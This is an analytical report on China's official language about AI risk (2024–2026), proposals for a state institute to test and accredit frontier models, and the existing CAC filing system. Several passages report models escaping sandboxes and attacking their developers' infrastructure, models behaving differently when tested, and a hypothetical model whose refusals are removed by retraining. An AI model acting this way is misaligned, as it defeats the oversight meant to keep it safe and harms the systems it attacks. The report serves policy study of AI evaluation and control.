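Chinese officials closely study the wording of leaders' speeches and Party documents because a new phrase can be an instruction to act. In five texts between July 2024 and July 2026, the leadership's language on AI risk became more specific, though less steadily than a list of the new phrases would suggest.

The Central Committee's call for "oversight systems" at its July 2024 plenum made AI safety a national priority, and the official English translation used "safety" where some earlier translations had used "security". The decision did not mention loss of control, testing or warning systems. A Party study guide added that safety must not be sacrificed for development and urged preventive action, but the official explanation of the decision referred to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Singer and colleagues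 found a closer match with the scientists' concerns in a *People's Daily* article by a senior official in Jiangsu province, who wanted research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. Such an article carries much less weight than the decision.

At a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented" risks and challenges. Chinese leaders had never used this word for AI risks before, according to Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing for DigiChina. Xi also called for systems for "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", in the English version published by Beijing Review. The official summary included a whole paragraph on safety, which usually gets only a sentence or two in such documents.

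Much of the rest had appeared in earlier policy. Leaders had used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" at the Politburo's first AI session, in 2018. Wagner and Zhou also found similar warning and emergency mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms and in the national emergency plan, which the government had revised in February 2025. They concluded that Xi was giving existing priorities more emphasis. Xi named no particular danger, and Toner noted that the summary did not mention language models, AI agents or superintelligence. An early-warning system could equally be used to detect deepfakes or signs that models are evading control.

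The phrase "loss of control" first appeared in this sequence in Xi's speech at the January 2026 session on future industries, which was not mainly about AI. In *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Planning ahead for and developing future industries"), Xi (2026) again called for monitoring, warning and emergency systems, this time to deal in advance with new risks such as technological loss of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and misuse of data. The industries he listed included robots and other "embodied" AI, but also biomanufacturing, hydrogen, fusion and brain-computer interfaces, and loss of control could mean something quite different in each.

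Outsiders did not learn of the phrase for four months. The official summary published the day after the session mentioned only guarding against "related risks", and the full text appeared in the Party journal *Qiushi* on 1 June (Xinhua, *Xi's article on developing future industries to be published*, 2026). Speaking about AI to provincial and ministerial leaders ten days before the session, Xi had used much milder words, saying that it brought "some latent hazards" (一些潜在隐患) along with its benefits (Xi, *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话*, 2026). If he was already deeply worried about AI escaping control, he did not say so to the officials who would have to act on it.

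The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 sets policy for 2026 to 2030 and guides budgets and ministries' priorities, so its wording matters more in practice than that of most speeches. The previous plan had only briefly mentioned AI safety technology. In the new one, the government committed itself to managing risks throughout the life of an AI system, with safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Concordia AI noted how closely this followed Xi's words of April 2025. On testing, the government promised to strengthen security assessments and the registration of algorithms. Regulators already run these procedures, and a promise to strengthen them doesn't amount to a new scheme for frontier models.

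The plan's only examples of risks are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. It doesn't list loss of control, although it calls for "exploring pathways" towards AGI. The minister of industry and information technology came closer to raising this risk at a press conference during the same meetings, where he stressed that AI must remain under people's control.

In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time and gave the keynote. In DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified the speech as his first known mention of loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI. Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks arise within the technology, and Arcesati thought the distinction might be a clue that Xi was worried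 about flaws in the design of models. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group found it striking that Xi gave safety a prominent place in the speech, because leaders had usually left it to the end of their remarks on AI or mentioned it only briefly.

Xi called for new laws, systems to monitor technical risks and arrangements for emergencies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Xi also repeated his support for open-source AI without qualification, which would be odd if he thought today's Chinese models might escape control.

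### Whether the advocates changed the leadership's thinking

Singer and colleagues cautiously argue that the advocates helped bring about the change. Their paper appeared in June 2025, so it covers only the first two of the five texts. They describe a well-connected group that, after years of warnings, launched CnAISDA with the government's support. Two months later, the Politburo held its second session on AI, and Xi gave his strongest warning yet. They inferred that the group "may be influencing" the leadership. They also pointed to the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed under an industry alliance guided by MIIT, a domestic version of the pledges developers made at the Seoul summit. The commitments are good evidence that Chinese industry can adopt foreign safety ideas, but they provide little evidence about Xi.

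Shared wording is weaker evidence of the researchers' influence than it first appears. In his contribution to DigiChina, Scott Singer noted that Xi had described AI as a "global public good", and traced the phrase to statements such as one that scientists signed in Venice in September 2024. The scientists applied it to AI safety, arguing that everyone gains when someone prevents a catastrophe, so countries should share the work. But Xi applied it to AI itself, and in the Beijing Review text he moves straight on to international cooperation and helping poorer countries build up their technology. If he borrowed the phrase from the scientists, he used it to argue for spreading AI.

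The phrase also had a Chinese source. Xue Lan was the lead drafter of a paper on AI safety as a global public good that several Chinese institutions issued in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting. This makes it less likely that the idea came to Beijing from Venice, but it could have reached policymakers more directly through Xue, who already advised the State Council.

Xi's speechwriters could also have found "monitoring, early warning and emergency response" in several places. The scientists in Venice had asked for early-warning thresholds, and CnAISDA repeated the request at its launch. Chinese emergency planners had used similar language for their own purposes, and so had the ethics committee that Xue chaired. The similarity between Xi's words and the Venice and CnAISDA documents therefore doesn't show that he took the idea from them.

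Singer and colleagues themselves give some of the best reasons for doubt. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions, and they say that people worried about catastrophe are a minority in Chinese AI policy. Advisers on the other side also have access. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes "accelerationist" advisers who see AI as an answer to China's economic troubles. If access were enough to produce influence, these advisers should have moved policy in the opposite direction.

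One rival explanation is that Chinese models got better. Lu argues that leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese developers lagged, and began to take it seriously as the models approached the frontier. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe a similar but longer cycle, in which the Party uses technology for growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made China feel stronger, and Xi's warning followed in April.

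This explains the timing of the April session at least as well as the launch of CnAISDA does, since both events happened in the same few weeks. It explains the plenum less well, because the plenum made AI safety a priority six months before DeepSeek's breakthrough. It also doesn't explain why the leadership eventually chose the words "loss of control", since a confident Party could have tightened only its rules on content. Singer co-wrote both papers, and the two explanations are compatible. Better models may have made the leaders willing to listen to advice on safety, and the advocates may have provided it.

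Diplomacy offers another explanation. Chinese leaders often used their most vivid language in front of foreigners. At Davos in January 2024, Li Qiang called human control of AI a red line. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety measures to the brakes on a car there a year later, and in March 2025 China's ambassador to Washington talked about Pandora's box. Lu thinks such language helps China win over international audiences, especially in markets where Chinese and American companies compete. Xi had a further reason to use it when he spoke to an international audience in Shanghai in July 2026, because his government and Trump's had agreed in May to start new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

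The January 2026 speech is the best evidence against a purely diplomatic explanation. Xi gave it to the Politburo months before the summit, and *Qiushi*, which printed it, is a journal for Party members. The speech isn't conclusive evidence, because the phrase became public only after the summit and *Qiushi* could have edited the text before printing it. The Five-Year Plan fits the diplomatic explanation better, because ministries have to carry it out and it doesn't mention loss of control.

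The remaining possibility is that Xi and the scientists use the same words for different things. Arcesati points out that "controllable" (可控) in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The April 2025 summary uses it in two of these settings, in the formula about safe and reliable AI and in a call for chips and software that foreigners cannot cut off. "Loss of control" (失控) is harder to read this way, and Arcesati thinks Xi probably did mean AI systems going wrong. But she doubts that he shares the scientists' specific fear of a capable system pursuing aims of its own. The day before his speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay in which human control also included preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. That worry is about dependence on machines, which a model could cause even if it passed every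 test for dangerous behaviour.

News reports from September 2026 suggest a similar gap. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found policymakers preparing for some of the risks that researchers at Anthropic had described. A CNA report with the same title added that policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. That view is hard to reconcile with Yao's claim that we face elimination if we do nothing, although either could lead an official to fund better testing.

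The order of events makes it possible that the advocates influenced the leadership. They had been warning about loss of control for years before Xi mentioned it, and some of them had ways to reach people who draft policy. Shared wording adds a little more evidence, because it shows that officials and scientists were drawing on a common vocabulary. But we can't tell from it who took the words from whom, particularly after years of dialogues and glossaries meant to give people the same terms.

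Officials have every reason to copy a phrase once Xi has used it, so their repetition of it is limited evidence of what they think. The monitoring and warning systems in the Five-Year Plan mostly show that its drafters drew on his speech. Public debate is not a reliable guide either. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that political control keeps the debate quiet and that silence should not be taken for consent. Advisers who disagree with the leadership, in either direction, may be saying so only in private.

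Influence on Chinese policymakers is easier to trace for jobs than for loss of control. Sheehan (2026), in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, asked roughly a dozen Chinese people who inform AI policy to rank seven risks over the coming decade. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, virtually level with misinformation and far ahead of the rest. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, but it agrees with other evidence. Large employers warned a vice premier about the effect on their workforces and left him "shaken", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Semafor's *China tries to balances AI push with job displacement fears*, and the government later told companies not to cut roles because of AI. The Five-Year Plan repeatedly mentions employment and promises monitoring, retraining and support for people who lose work. We can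 therefore see who gave the warning about jobs, who heard it and what the government did next. For loss of control, we have the warnings and Xi's words, but no comparable account of how one led to the other.

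## The proposal for a state institute that verifies and accredits models

Nobody appears to have published a complete plan for a Chinese state institute that tests frontier models and accredits those that pass. Zhang Hongjiang, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, or their organisations, have each called for something that would fit into such a plan. The proposal is therefore a composite, and its supporters might well disagree about a full version.

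### Who has asked for what

The simplest version of the proposal is Zhang Hongjiang's demand for safety certification of every future model, though he hasn't said who should do the certifying. When Yicai's interviewer asked him about specific regulatory measures in September 2026, he returned to the nuclear industry's spending on safety (程, 2026, *专访张宏江：全球对AI安全科研的经费投入远远不够*, the longer Chinese version of the interview).

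Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang asked for an institute in July 2024, but apparently not one that approves models. The demand for approval comes from IDAIS, the international dialogues they helped to convene. Signatories of its Venice statement wanted developers to demonstrate to "domestic authorities" that their systems would not cross red lines. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an account of the meeting, gives these authorities other jobs, such as registering models and agreeing on tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a planned response. The authorities could be a new institute, CAC or several ministries at once. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the Venice statement, so combining their two demands into an accrediting institute is reasonable, but they do not appear to have done so themselves.

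Xue Lan has written more about the style of regulation than about who should carry it out. He and two co-authors proposed matching different types of AI risk to different regulatory tools, because bureaucratic regulators struggle to keep up with fast-moving technology. Their proposal supports strict checks for a few models and light ones for the rest, and counts against sending every model through one slow office. In April 2026 he spoke at a meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill, where Chinese and American scholars warned of existential risks and asked for more international cooperation (Tsinghua I-AIIG, 2026).

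Zeng Yi's version is more international. He co-led a report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University for the World Internet Conference, a forum that CAC organises. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, they objected that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border evaluations of frontier models, and called for a system centred on the United Nations. After holding a workshop in Singapore, Concordia AI proposed in AI Safety in China's *Concordia AI and AI Verify Foundation AI Safety and Risk Management Workshop* that national governments require risk assessments and reports, while countries jointly define the red lines.

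Two lesser-known contributions are more useful for designing an institute. Dong Ting (2026), an associate professor at Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* for independent tests before and after release. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), researchers at Tsinghua, Fudan, Tongji, Oxford and Williams College, propose in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* using the existing registry of generative AI services and approving a model only after it has passed tests for dangerous capabilities.

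| Version | Body in charge | Condition for release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, 2024 | A new Chinese institute | None reported | None reported |
| IDAIS, Venice, 2024 | "Domestic authorities" | Evidence that the model will not cross red lines | Developers gather the evidence and independent experts may review it |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Unspecified | Safety certification | Unspecified |
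| Dong, 2026 | Unspecified | Rigorous evaluation, with no formal approval | Independent third parties |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Existing regulators | A company safety policy and a pass in dangerous-capability tests | Developers, perhaps with a common set of tests |

Only Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang clearly asked for a new Chinese institute, and their proposal is the least detailed. A government could adopt most of the other ideas without creating a new institute.

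### How the procedure would work

The Venice signatories would start the full procedure at their early-warning threshold, a level of ability at which a model might come close to a red line. They gave no number for that threshold, and it is hard to see how they could have. Nobody knows a model's abilities until somebody tests it, so the institute needs a less demanding way to decide which models to test.

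The obvious criterion is the computing power used in training, which the EU's AI Act uses. But a company can train a fairly small model on the outputs of a stronger one and make it more capable than its training compute would suggest. A better rule might require developers to run a short set of standard tests on every large model and notify the institute of any that scores close to the best model already approved. None of the proponents has gone into this much detail.

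They also leave some doubt about when the duty begins. China's current filing rules apply to services for the public that could influence opinion, so a model that a company uses only in-house can escape them. That gap may soon matter. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red line on self-improvement, but such a model could cross that line months before anyone outside the company used the model. The Oxford signatories' demand for evidence during training would cover this case, while an institute that waited for the launch would miss it.

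The proponents say little about access to the models. Dong wants independent checks that don't expose a model's weights or the developer's trade secrets. He points to cryptographic methods that can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the weights or data. Developers could also keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, which would make it harder to submit one model and release another.

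For an open-weight model this probably isn't enough. The testers also have to try retraining the model, as anyone who downloads it can, so they need either the weights or permission to retrain it on the developer's machines. The developer has less reason to object, since it plans to publish the weights anyway. The institute would still have to guard the weights well, because a leak would make the model public before the institute had decided whether to accredit it.

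Researchers, companies and regulators agree more on which risks to test. Dong names attack code, dangerous knowledge, deception and manipulation, which overlap heavily with the Beijing red lines. The current national standard lists 31 risks, ranging from forbidden content to unreliable service, and Zhang and colleagues would add tests for catastrophic risks. DeepSeek published a risk policy around the start of December 2026 that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has almost the same four categories.

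Turning the lists into a pass mark is much harder. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI made a serious attempt in July 2025 with a voluntary framework, which Zhang and colleagues describe. It has yellow lines, which call for more protection and oversight, and red lines, which can lead to restrictions on further development or release. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework pairs it with sets of exam-style biology questions. An institute could easily set a pass mark for these questions, but it would be guessing which score means that an amateur could now make a pathogen.

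Someone also needs the authority to set the standard that models must meet. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether developers would choose their own thresholds, as under California's law on frontier models, or whether the state would prescribe precautions at fixed ones. Only the second option amounts to accreditation against a stated standard. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where people who know how to evaluate models often lack the power to regulate them, and regulators lack the skill to evaluate them. Most likely, the institute would draft the standard and a ministry would adopt it. The ministry could then weaken the standard to promote growth, or add political content to the test.

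It is less clear what should happen after a failure. The Oxford signatories' demand for immediate shutdown is a rule for emergencies, and most failures before release would presumably be less severe. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Venice statement as published in Noema, returns to the Beijing idea of making market access depend on compliance with global standards. None of these statements sets a deadline for the institute or gives the developer a right of appeal. Both omissions matter a good deal because the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, so a half-year wait for an answer would in effect be a refusal.

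The American treatment of Fable 5 shows that refusing to approve a model can work as an order to fix it. According to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, the Commerce Department lifted its ban after Anthropic had "fiddled with its safety protections". But a developer can't tell what to fix if the criteria are unpublished. A Chinese institute could improve on this by publishing the test results that led to a refusal.

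Approval would also have to expire. Dong insists verification "cannot be a one-off certificate", because developers update models quickly and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. New software around the same weights may be as important a reason to test again as new weights, which are the obvious one. In early 2026 many Chinese companies and local governments took up OpenClaw, an open-source agent that lets a language model act on a user's computer. China's national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data, and regulators restricted its use in state bodies. Testing the underlying model in a chat window might not have revealed this risk. In the Yicai interview, Zhang Hongjiang said he expected agents with long-term memory to be an important next step and a greater safety risk. It would make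 sense for a certificate to state which tools, memory and permissions the model had during testing, and to lapse when the developer adds more.

### Testing the models or approving the testers

The institute could run the tests itself, which fits the London signatories' call for national testing capacity. Secrecy is a good reason to do this, because an effective test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains information about building one, and a government would want as few laboratories as possible to hold that information. But developers would probably have to wait for a single institute to test their models, and if it both wrote and marked the tests, few people could catch its mistakes.

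Alternatively, the institute could approve university and commercial laboratories and rely on their results, which is what standards lawyers mean by accreditation. This arrangement fits the Oxford signatories' demand in IDAIS (2023) for third-party audits and Dong's call for tests that other laboratories can repeat. It would handle many more models, but a developer who chooses and pays its own examiner will tend to prefer a lenient one.

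Aviation regulators have faced this choice for decades. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) issues a type certificate when an aircraft design meets its safety standards. The manufacturer does much of the testing under a programme agreed with the CAAC, which checks the evidence and takes part in test flights. The C919, China's first large modern airliner, first flew in May 2017 and received its type certificate in September 2022.

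The Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegated certification can go wrong. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and treated the aircraft as an update of an older design. Two crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In March 2019 China's aviation regulator, the CAAC, grounded the aircraft before the American regulator did. An AI institute that relied on outside laboratories would need enough experts of its own to recognise bad evidence, and the power to act when a certificate proved wrong. It should also be suspicious when a developer describes a new model as a small update.

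Other parts of the aviation system are a poor fit for AI models. A developer could release several generations of a model in the five years that the C919 spent in flight tests. Engineers have a good theory of why wings break and a long record of accidents to learn from, but nobody has either for loss of control over AI. The CAAC could ground the 737 MAX in China because it knew where the aircraft were, whereas no regulator could find and shut down every copy of an open-weight model.

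Whichever form the institute took, it would fill a gap. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, says that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government, she said in an interview that ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises. The State Council called for testing and certification in June 2026, but that falls well short of setting up an institute that can reject a model.

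### Why check models instead of stopping them

The proponents mostly want AI development to continue. Dong argues that repeatable tests by outsiders would turn safety spending from "a compliance cost of doubtful value" into an investment whose value a company can demonstrate. A bank or hospital might pay more for a model that had passed. Dong also thinks recent advances suggest that stronger safeguards need not weaken a model's general abilities. If so, an institute could ask developers for fixes without making them fall behind, but this is unlikely to be true of every safeguard. For instance, removing a model's ability to find software flaws also makes it less useful to the people who fix them.

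Officials have their own reasons to favor testing. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) on version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework concludes that a highly effective evaluation system will be critical to making frontier AI in China safer without heavy-handed regulation. Version 2.0 paid much more attention to the risks of open-source models, which the government has generally supported. Testing lets the government keep supporting these models while holding back the occasional dangerous one. The government issued version 3.0 in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

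Some Americans have reached the same position. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheap model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks, and people in Washington began discussing restrictions on Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed requiring all models, including American ones, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the market. A Chinese certificate that foreigners trusted could therefore have commercial value. Dong doubts that the two countries would trust each other's certificates yet, and complains that American safety terms have also served as tools of industrial policy. A Chinese institute that tested foreign models would face the same suspicion.

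A pause would work quite differently. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). In November the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might threaten human survival in an intelligence explosion, but, as jacquesthibs notes, it did not call for slowing down.

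China could start accrediting its own models on its own, whereas a useful pause needs at least two countries. But proponents of testing tend to overlook that a pause holds back dangers nobody has thought of, while an institute can only test for the dangers on its list. A pause also gives researchers time to improve the tests. Someone who thinks today's tests are poor should therefore find a pause more attractive and the institute less so, even if a pause is politically much harder.

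The conditional prohibition that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2025 differs mainly in its default, which is that superintelligence stays banned until there is broad scientific consensus and public support for lifting the ban. No developer could win an exemption by arguing its own case well. A state institute would judge one model at a time, and most scientists could disagree with its verdict. The two approaches might have much the same effect on superintelligence if the state institute demanded a safety case that nobody could yet write. Even then, officials could change the institute's standard quietly, while lifting the prohibition would require an open argument.

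### Company safety policies and emergency planning

Zhang and colleagues start from the frontier safety policy, a document that many American developers already have. A company uses it to set out levels of dangerous capability, promise to test for them, and say what it will do when a model reaches each one. For example, a company might promise to encrypt and isolate the weights of any model that could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, and to keep that model off the market until its safeguards work.

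The proposal is framed as ordinary Chinese emergency planning. Chinese law divides the handling of emergencies into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and the national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A safety policy belongs to prevention, and regular capability tests belong to monitoring, as seismographs do for earthquakes. To register a generative AI service, a developer would therefore also have to adopt a safety policy, and its model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities. The proposal suggests the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests as one option.

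With the second requirement, their scheme is close to accreditation. The main differences are that developers might run the tests themselves and that no new institute would be needed. A company policy can also cover things that an examiner of finished models never sees, such as how the developer protects its weights during training and what it plans to do about a model it hasn't built yet. An institute could usefully ask applicants for such a policy.

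Voluntary company safety policies have a poor record. Three Chinese developers, including Zhipu and MiniMax, promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety policy, but none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote. Western companies have broken promises too. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a companion post to the paper, criticizes DeepSeek for publishing the weights of its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing.

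DeepSeek's new policy partly answers that complaint by setting stricter safety requirements for releasing the company's most advanced models. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also disclosed new restrictions. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, which had an interest in making Chinese companies look responsible, but the changes are fairly specific. They weaken the argument that only the state can make Chinese developers act, but they also make an institute easier to introduce, since it could begin by checking whether the companies keep these promises.

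### One open-weight model from notice to release

MiniMax's M4 is an example of the kind of model the institute would assess. In the company's own tests, M4 broke encryption schemes that had no publicly reported breaks. Ma reports that it also chained software flaws together to escape a sandbox and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax alone decided which capabilities to restrict in the public version and which limited set of domestic research institutions to offer them to.

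Suppose another Chinese developer has trained a similar model, called Lantern, and wants to publish its weights. The numbers below are invented, and the procedure follows the inferences above where the proposals leave gaps.

Ninety days before the planned release, the developer notifies the institute and sends its safety policy, the results of the short standard tests, and a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would change if anyone altered the file. Lantern's score on cyber tasks is close to that of the best model already approved, so the institute requires full testing and copies the weights to computers with no outside connection.

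The testers first try Lantern as submitted, and it refuses nearly every request for attack code. They then retrain it on a few thousand examples, as anyone who downloads it could. After a day, it no longer refuses. The altered model breaks out of a test network in six of 20 attempts. It gives a novice little help with biology beyond what a search engine offers. The testers find no sign that it behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, though they can't rule this out.

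If Lantern were a closed model, the institute might approve it on condition that the developer filtered requests and watched for misuse. Publishing the weights would remove both protections. The institute therefore bars the developer from publishing them but lets it run Lantern as an online service under those conditions. It also gives security teams early access so they can use the model to find and fix flaws in common software. The Straits Times noted that Chinese developers promote open weights partly because defenders can inspect and adapt them. A delay of this kind preserves some of that benefit.

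The developer can now keep Lantern as a paid service, or try to train the dangerous skill out and apply again. It applies again with new weights and a new fingerprint, and the institute repeats the cyber tests and a sample of the others. The decision now depends on how much work it takes to bring the skill back. If a day's retraining restores it, the refusal stands. Here the testers fail to restore it using about as much computing power as teaching the skill to a weaker model from scratch would take. The institute approves publication five months after the first notice, two months later than the developer had planned.

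Four months later, a hobbyist connects Lantern to a new agent program with long-term memory, and the combination breaks into a company's network. The institute suspends the certificate and Chinese cloud providers stop offering the model, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

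## The case for relying on existing state controls

The CAC already decides which chatbots can be released to the Chinese public, so an institute like the one that examined Lantern would overlap with its work. Some officials would rather extend the existing system under Party leadership. Compliance Week's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) expresses a similar view in its title. Mythos is an Anthropic model known for its skill at finding software flaws.

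Relying on existing controls would avoid setting up a new institute, which would need staff, legal powers and a place among agencies that already compete over AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has legal powers that the British institute lacks. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help, and regulators can suspend a service that refuses to correct a violation. No foreign government can interrupt this oversight by asking companies to stop cooperating.

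State media say China keeps adding to its AI controls. In a July 2026 commentary, Xinhua listed an amended Cybersecurity Law that now covers AI, separate rules for deepfakes and generative AI, and standards on AI ethics. Xinhua also said that keeping AI controllable did not mean shackling it.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave one of the fullest official accounts of AI risk in an essay of 13 September 2026 in CAC's magazine. Caixin gives the essay's title as 全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展, roughly "Build a comprehensive AI security barrier and promote AI's sound and orderly development". Chen opened with Xi's instructions. In the English version on David Cowhig's translation blog (2026), innovation is "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement".

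Chen then set out six categories of risk, which the financial site JRJ reproduced in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). In his order, they are:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026.
2. **Cyberattacks.** AI can now find software flaws and link them into an attack automatically, which endangers critical infrastructure. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking the change.
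3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign products. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw, nicknamed "lobster", can expose a user's device to outsiders.
4. **Technological monopoly.** Some countries use export controls, industry standards and closed-source products to hold others back.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify prejudice, and automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible.
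6. **War.** AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, as Chen thought the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran had shown.

None of the six is loss of control. Foreign or hostile actors are prominent in the first four, and a domestic institute that tested Chinese models would do little about most of these. It could do more about cyberattacks, since a Chinese open-weight model with Mythos's skills would also be available to China's enemies.

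The order is only modest evidence of Chen's priorities. Party doctrine treats political security as the foundation of national security, so a security minister would probably put it first in any such list. Halter (2026) reads more into the essay, arguing in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* that the Party worries most about what AI could do to its political control.

That fits Chen's list better than CAC's. *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (太原新闻网, 2026) reports that Wang Lihong, a deputy head of CAC's cybersecurity bureau, named five AI risks at a press conference twelve days before the essay appeared. Her second was that leaps in models' abilities were upsetting the usual approach to cybersecurity and creating a risk of extreme loss of control. She cited recent cases in which frontier models had escaped a sandbox during safety tests and attacked real systems. So the agency that runs the filing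 system has publicly acknowledged the scientists' main fear, even though the intelligence minister left it off his list.

Wang's fifth risk overlaps with Chen's fourth, but she also accused certain countries of producing false test reports on AI models to smear other countries' technology. An official who believes this has a reason to want strong Chinese testers, but perhaps also a reason to keep embarrassing results private.

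According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wanted closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. He also called for research on AI trends, chips and basic software, and for faster legislation on AI. The article does not mention a new testing institute.

Two of these remedies could help a testing scheme, since security reviewers could check for dangerous capabilities and the platform could collect reports of models misbehaving. But reviewers who followed the priorities in Chen's list would check for political rumours first.

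Chen also conceded, under his fifth risk, that laws, ethical principles and governance mechanisms often lag behind the technology. He argues that the state should strengthen China's present controls. This is compatible with much of what the scientists want, as long as existing agencies do it.

### How a service gets its filing number

The filing covers a service, although people often speak of "filing a model". Under the 2023 rules, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. For a company launching a chatbot on its own model, the procedure works roughly like this:

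1. The company assesses the service against TC260's standard, or hires someone to do so, and writes a report on the training data, the model's answers and the safeguards.
2. It sends the report to the CAC office in its province, together with the user agreement, the rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials access to the model.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and question the model themselves. They can send the application back for changes.
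4. If they are satisfied, they forward it to CAC in Beijing for a further review.
5. CAC issues a filing number and publishes it, and the company displays the number to users.
6. After launch, the company monitors the service, corrects unlawful output and answers to inspectors.

A company that builds on someone else's filed model follows a lighter procedure called registration (登记). For example, a travel company that connects its trip planner to a filed model doesn't have to file the model again, but it remains responsible for the planner.

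On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security explained that filing is an entry procedure and "not proof of safety" (不是安全证明). The bureau evidently thinks some companies misunderstand this. Companies that offer an application to the public must complete their own registration and security assessment, even if the underlying model has a filing number.

The bureau also complained about companies that buy security equipment and leave it unused, or announce rules and never apply them. It called this the most common form of sham compliance. If a company can't prove that it has followed its own rules, inspectors may treat those rules as evidence of bad management.

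The notice supports both sides of the argument about a new institute. It shows that the state doesn't rely only on a check before launch, since police can inspect what companies do afterwards. But it also makes it hard to present a filing number as a safety certificate, because the police say it isn't one.

### What the tests measure

TC260 set out the tests for generative AI in a technical document in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over in November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but a company that ignores the standard its reviewers use will struggle to get a number. The 2024 document gives these figures, which the national standard may have adjusted:

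| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum number of questions drawn | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse harmful questions? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
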